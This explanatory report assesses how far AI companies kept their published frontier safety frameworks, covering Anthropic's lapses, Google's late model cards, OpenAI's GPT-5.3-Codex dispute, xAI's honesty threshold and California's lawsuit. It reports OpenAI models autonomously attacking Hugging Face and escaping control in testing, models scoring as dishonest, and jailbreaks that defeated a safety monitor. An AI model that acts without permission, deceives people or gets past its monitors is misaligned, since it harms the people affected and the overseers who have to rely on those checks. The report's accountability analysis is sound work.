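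OpenAI could make that change when it rewrites the framework. On 18 August, it announced that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current approach, which includes sandboxes in research, alignment tests before internal use and protection against misuse after release. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework.

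CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short, so OpenAI evidently had some internal standard for release by then. If OpenAI published that standard and a similar one for training, outsiders could check whether the next Critical model met them.

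## How well companies have followed their own process

With Astra, OpenAI at least had a published rule that outsiders could compare with its conduct. Many AI developers have never published one.

### Who has made promises

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing one had passed that February. Signatories missing from METR's list include Mistral AI in France, IBM, Samsung, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

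No Chinese company is on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), did not sign the pledge either. The closest Chinese equivalent is a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, but it does not commit either company to anything. The gap matters because nobody can recall open weights if a problem is found after release. Releasing open weights does not by itself explain the gap, since Meta and NVIDIA have also done so and both have frameworks.

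Some of the twelve frameworks contain few commitments on extreme risk. Cohere's mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Five contain no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, so they have no commitment to halt that they could break. Anthropic set such conditions but has since withdrawn most of them.

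A company can fall short of its promises by breaking a rule, changing the rule before it applies, or writing the rule so loosely that hardly anything would break it.

### The lapses Anthropic reported

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. Three have come up already: it finished tests three days late, ran tests without basic elicitation techniques, and did not design its tests in one area around the promised sixfold buffer. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with tasks it considered better, without first updating the policy. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

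The three-day delay hardly matters. The missing elicitation and buffer are more serious because their effects could combine. With a sixfold buffer and tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic had a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If weak elicitation had hidden an ability until a model had more than 1.5 times the compute at which the tests should have raised a warning, the next model could have passed the danger level before anyone tested it. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Anthropic could not have said with confidence how close it came.

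Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by loosening or clarifying the rule. For the fourth, which concerned elicitation, it mainly changed its own practice. Revising the rules is understandable in a policy that nobody had tried before, but the same company broke the rules, judged the breaches harmless and then rewrote the rules.

Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would have had little chance of finding most of these lapses. Companies that have not published such a list may have had as many lapses or more.

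### Late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It published a short one 22 days later. According to TIME, Google released details of particular tests on 28 April, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had broken the spirit of its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, and the letter of its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved.

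Google responded in April that the model was an "experimental" release and that it had already run safety tests. It called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. In August, Google DeepMind said that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

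The evidence does not show that Google skipped its own tests before release. The pledge also sets no deadline for publishing results. But calling the model "experimental" was a weak excuse for the delay in publishing, because Google had already offered it to all its free users. The complaint about outside testing is stronger. Google did not answer direct questions about the institute's role in April, and later said the institute had received the model only after the release.

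Like Google, OpenAI has released a product before publishing its safety report. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously. It published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, so a delay like the one for Deep Research could now break the law.

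A later dispute concerned whether Google had to run new tests. Google had promised in its framework to run an evaluation after any "material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

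Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It then added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, though its second could still be true. In that case, Google kept its promise to test the model but left the public unable to check that it had.

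### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One dispute began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model exceeded the warning scores on all three of the company's main hacking tests. In one test, it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model was High but could not rule it out.

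OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after it happened. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal use would require.

The same passage explains why OpenAI considered the release permissible. It calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes.

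The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

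The critics have the better reading, because the clause on High cybersecurity models contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's framework does mention long tasks done without direction in connection with a similar safeguard, but under a research category whose rules were still unfinished.

OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule out that level of ability, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not found it. Yet its system card contains some evidence of autonomy. The US government's testers saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Working for a long time does not show that a model could sabotage a company unnoticed, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to try.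 These points belonged in a safeguards report, but they did not remove the need for one.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the wording before the release, which California's law allows. Instead it published its interpretation with the model. The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's models spent days attacking Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that those models clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI had said in February was missing.

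xAI's case involves a number, which makes it easier to judge. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts as an agent.

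xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could shift such a result by about three percentage points either way, so the score would not establish that the true rate was below half. A careful company would set the passing score lower, to leave room for error.

### Rules that changed before they applied

Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is the best-known example of a rule that changed before it applied. Anthropic made a smaller change closer to a release on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed its level 3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under it. The standard had already excluded from its scope "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated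 insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic may have been right that no company could yet stop such people. It announced the change and listed it in the policy's revision history. But the standard Opus 4 had to meet was weaker than the one in force two weeks earlier.

Companies have a strong incentive to change rules at such moments. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important the Midas Project has studied, because current laws do little to stop a company from weakening its rules.

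Companies should be able to change their rules, because some turn out to be mistaken. But a company could apply any looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change, so that it doesn't weaken the requirements for a model it is about to release.

### Rules too vague to break

After the Hugging Face intrusion, several safety experts argued that the models involved had already reached OpenAI's Critical level, at which the company had promised to halt development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The models had found and used previously unknown software flaws and worked without human guidance over a weekend. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

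OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition. It said that it was carrying out a thorough review and would publish what it learned.

Johnston thought a plain reading made the models Critical, but also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The definition also requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems. This wording is so loose that OpenAI could have defended either answer, so we can't tell from this episode whether it broke its rule.

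Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth has a similar problem. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model had reached the threshold. The framework also doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm in its two weapons thresholds.

A fair comparison of companies therefore has to consider how much each one promised as well as how often it broke its promises. xAI looks bad partly because it published a number that anyone could compare with a test score. A company that promised only to release models with "acceptable" honesty could have released the same model without an obvious breach.

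### Scores for frameworks and for conduct

Several groups have tried to grade the companies systematically. The best-known effort is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing:

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
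| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The overall grades also cover everyday harms, so they are only a rough guide to how a company handles extreme risk. The grades depend on the panel's judgment and on what companies disclose, and the institute that runs the index also campaigns for stricter regulation.

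In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks that METR had counted. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached 52%, so companies could avoid much of the shortfall by adopting what other AI companies already do. Closing the rest would require things that hardly any company does, such as stating in numbers how much risk it will tolerate.

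A document can score highly even if the company does not follow it. Anthropic's 2025 policy could earn credit for a promise to pause that the company withdrew two months after the study appeared, and xAI could earn credit for a numerical limit it had already declined to apply.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. A company with no public evidence gets no credit under this method, though it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The method also gives companies credit for evidence they chose to publish.

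The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks violations and policy changes on a public dashboard, and often notices ones that the companies have not announced. Because it looks for failures, its cases are not a random sample, and nobody can use them to calculate how often companies keep their promises.

### What California's investigation added

Scorers and watchdogs can examine only what companies disclose, while a state can demand more. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second complaint that the Midas Project made in September 2026. OpenAI's legally binding framework calls for the company to place each new model in a risk tier for dangers that include loss of control. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

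OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Astra's system card also reports many tests of whether the model would act without permission, so OpenAI did consider that danger. But the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has promised, so readers who don't know the tier cannot tell whether the company applied them.

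In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in mid-November (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

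The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". On this theory, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if the public relied on it and the company knowingly broke it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

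The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no scorecard had included. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control, so some of these cases may have been minor. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, even an investigator with subpoena power has had trouble learning whether the company followed its own rules.

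Regular reviews by independent experts could reveal such problems before a lawsuit does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Finding reviewers with no ties to the industry will be hard. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another of the writers has moved to the California agency that receives the companies' confidential risk summaries, a move that should help the state understand them.

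### Releases that test results changed

Test results have often changed how a company released a model. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Claude Opus 4 was one of these models. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI required users to log in to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. It also required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity, and it sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model.

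Delays are rarer, and the clearest examples are OpenAI's postponements of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no well-documented case of a company permanently abandoning a finished model because it failed a test for extreme risk.

The gates may still be useful. The frameworks let a company add safeguards and try again, so a bad result should usually lead to a later or narrower release. The restrictions also turned away customers and took up staff time. But a company can accept those losses and still be unwilling to give up a valuable product.

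A company's response to a failed safeguard test is more informative. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the AI monitor meant to block dangerous hacking requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks. In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed another, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 tries at each.

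OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its hired testers had found were "not blocking" and promised to fix them. It argued that the monitor was only one of several defences, and that the company could still detect and ban people who got past the monitor. That may have been a sound judgment, but the system card does not state how many jailbreaks would have stopped the release, or how easy they would have had to be.

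The public record probably also misses some occasions when a gate worked, because companies seldom announce that reviewers sent a model back for more work. Each company could help fill this gap by publishing an annual count of the releases its reviewers approved, delayed and refused, which would reveal nothing sensitive about the models.
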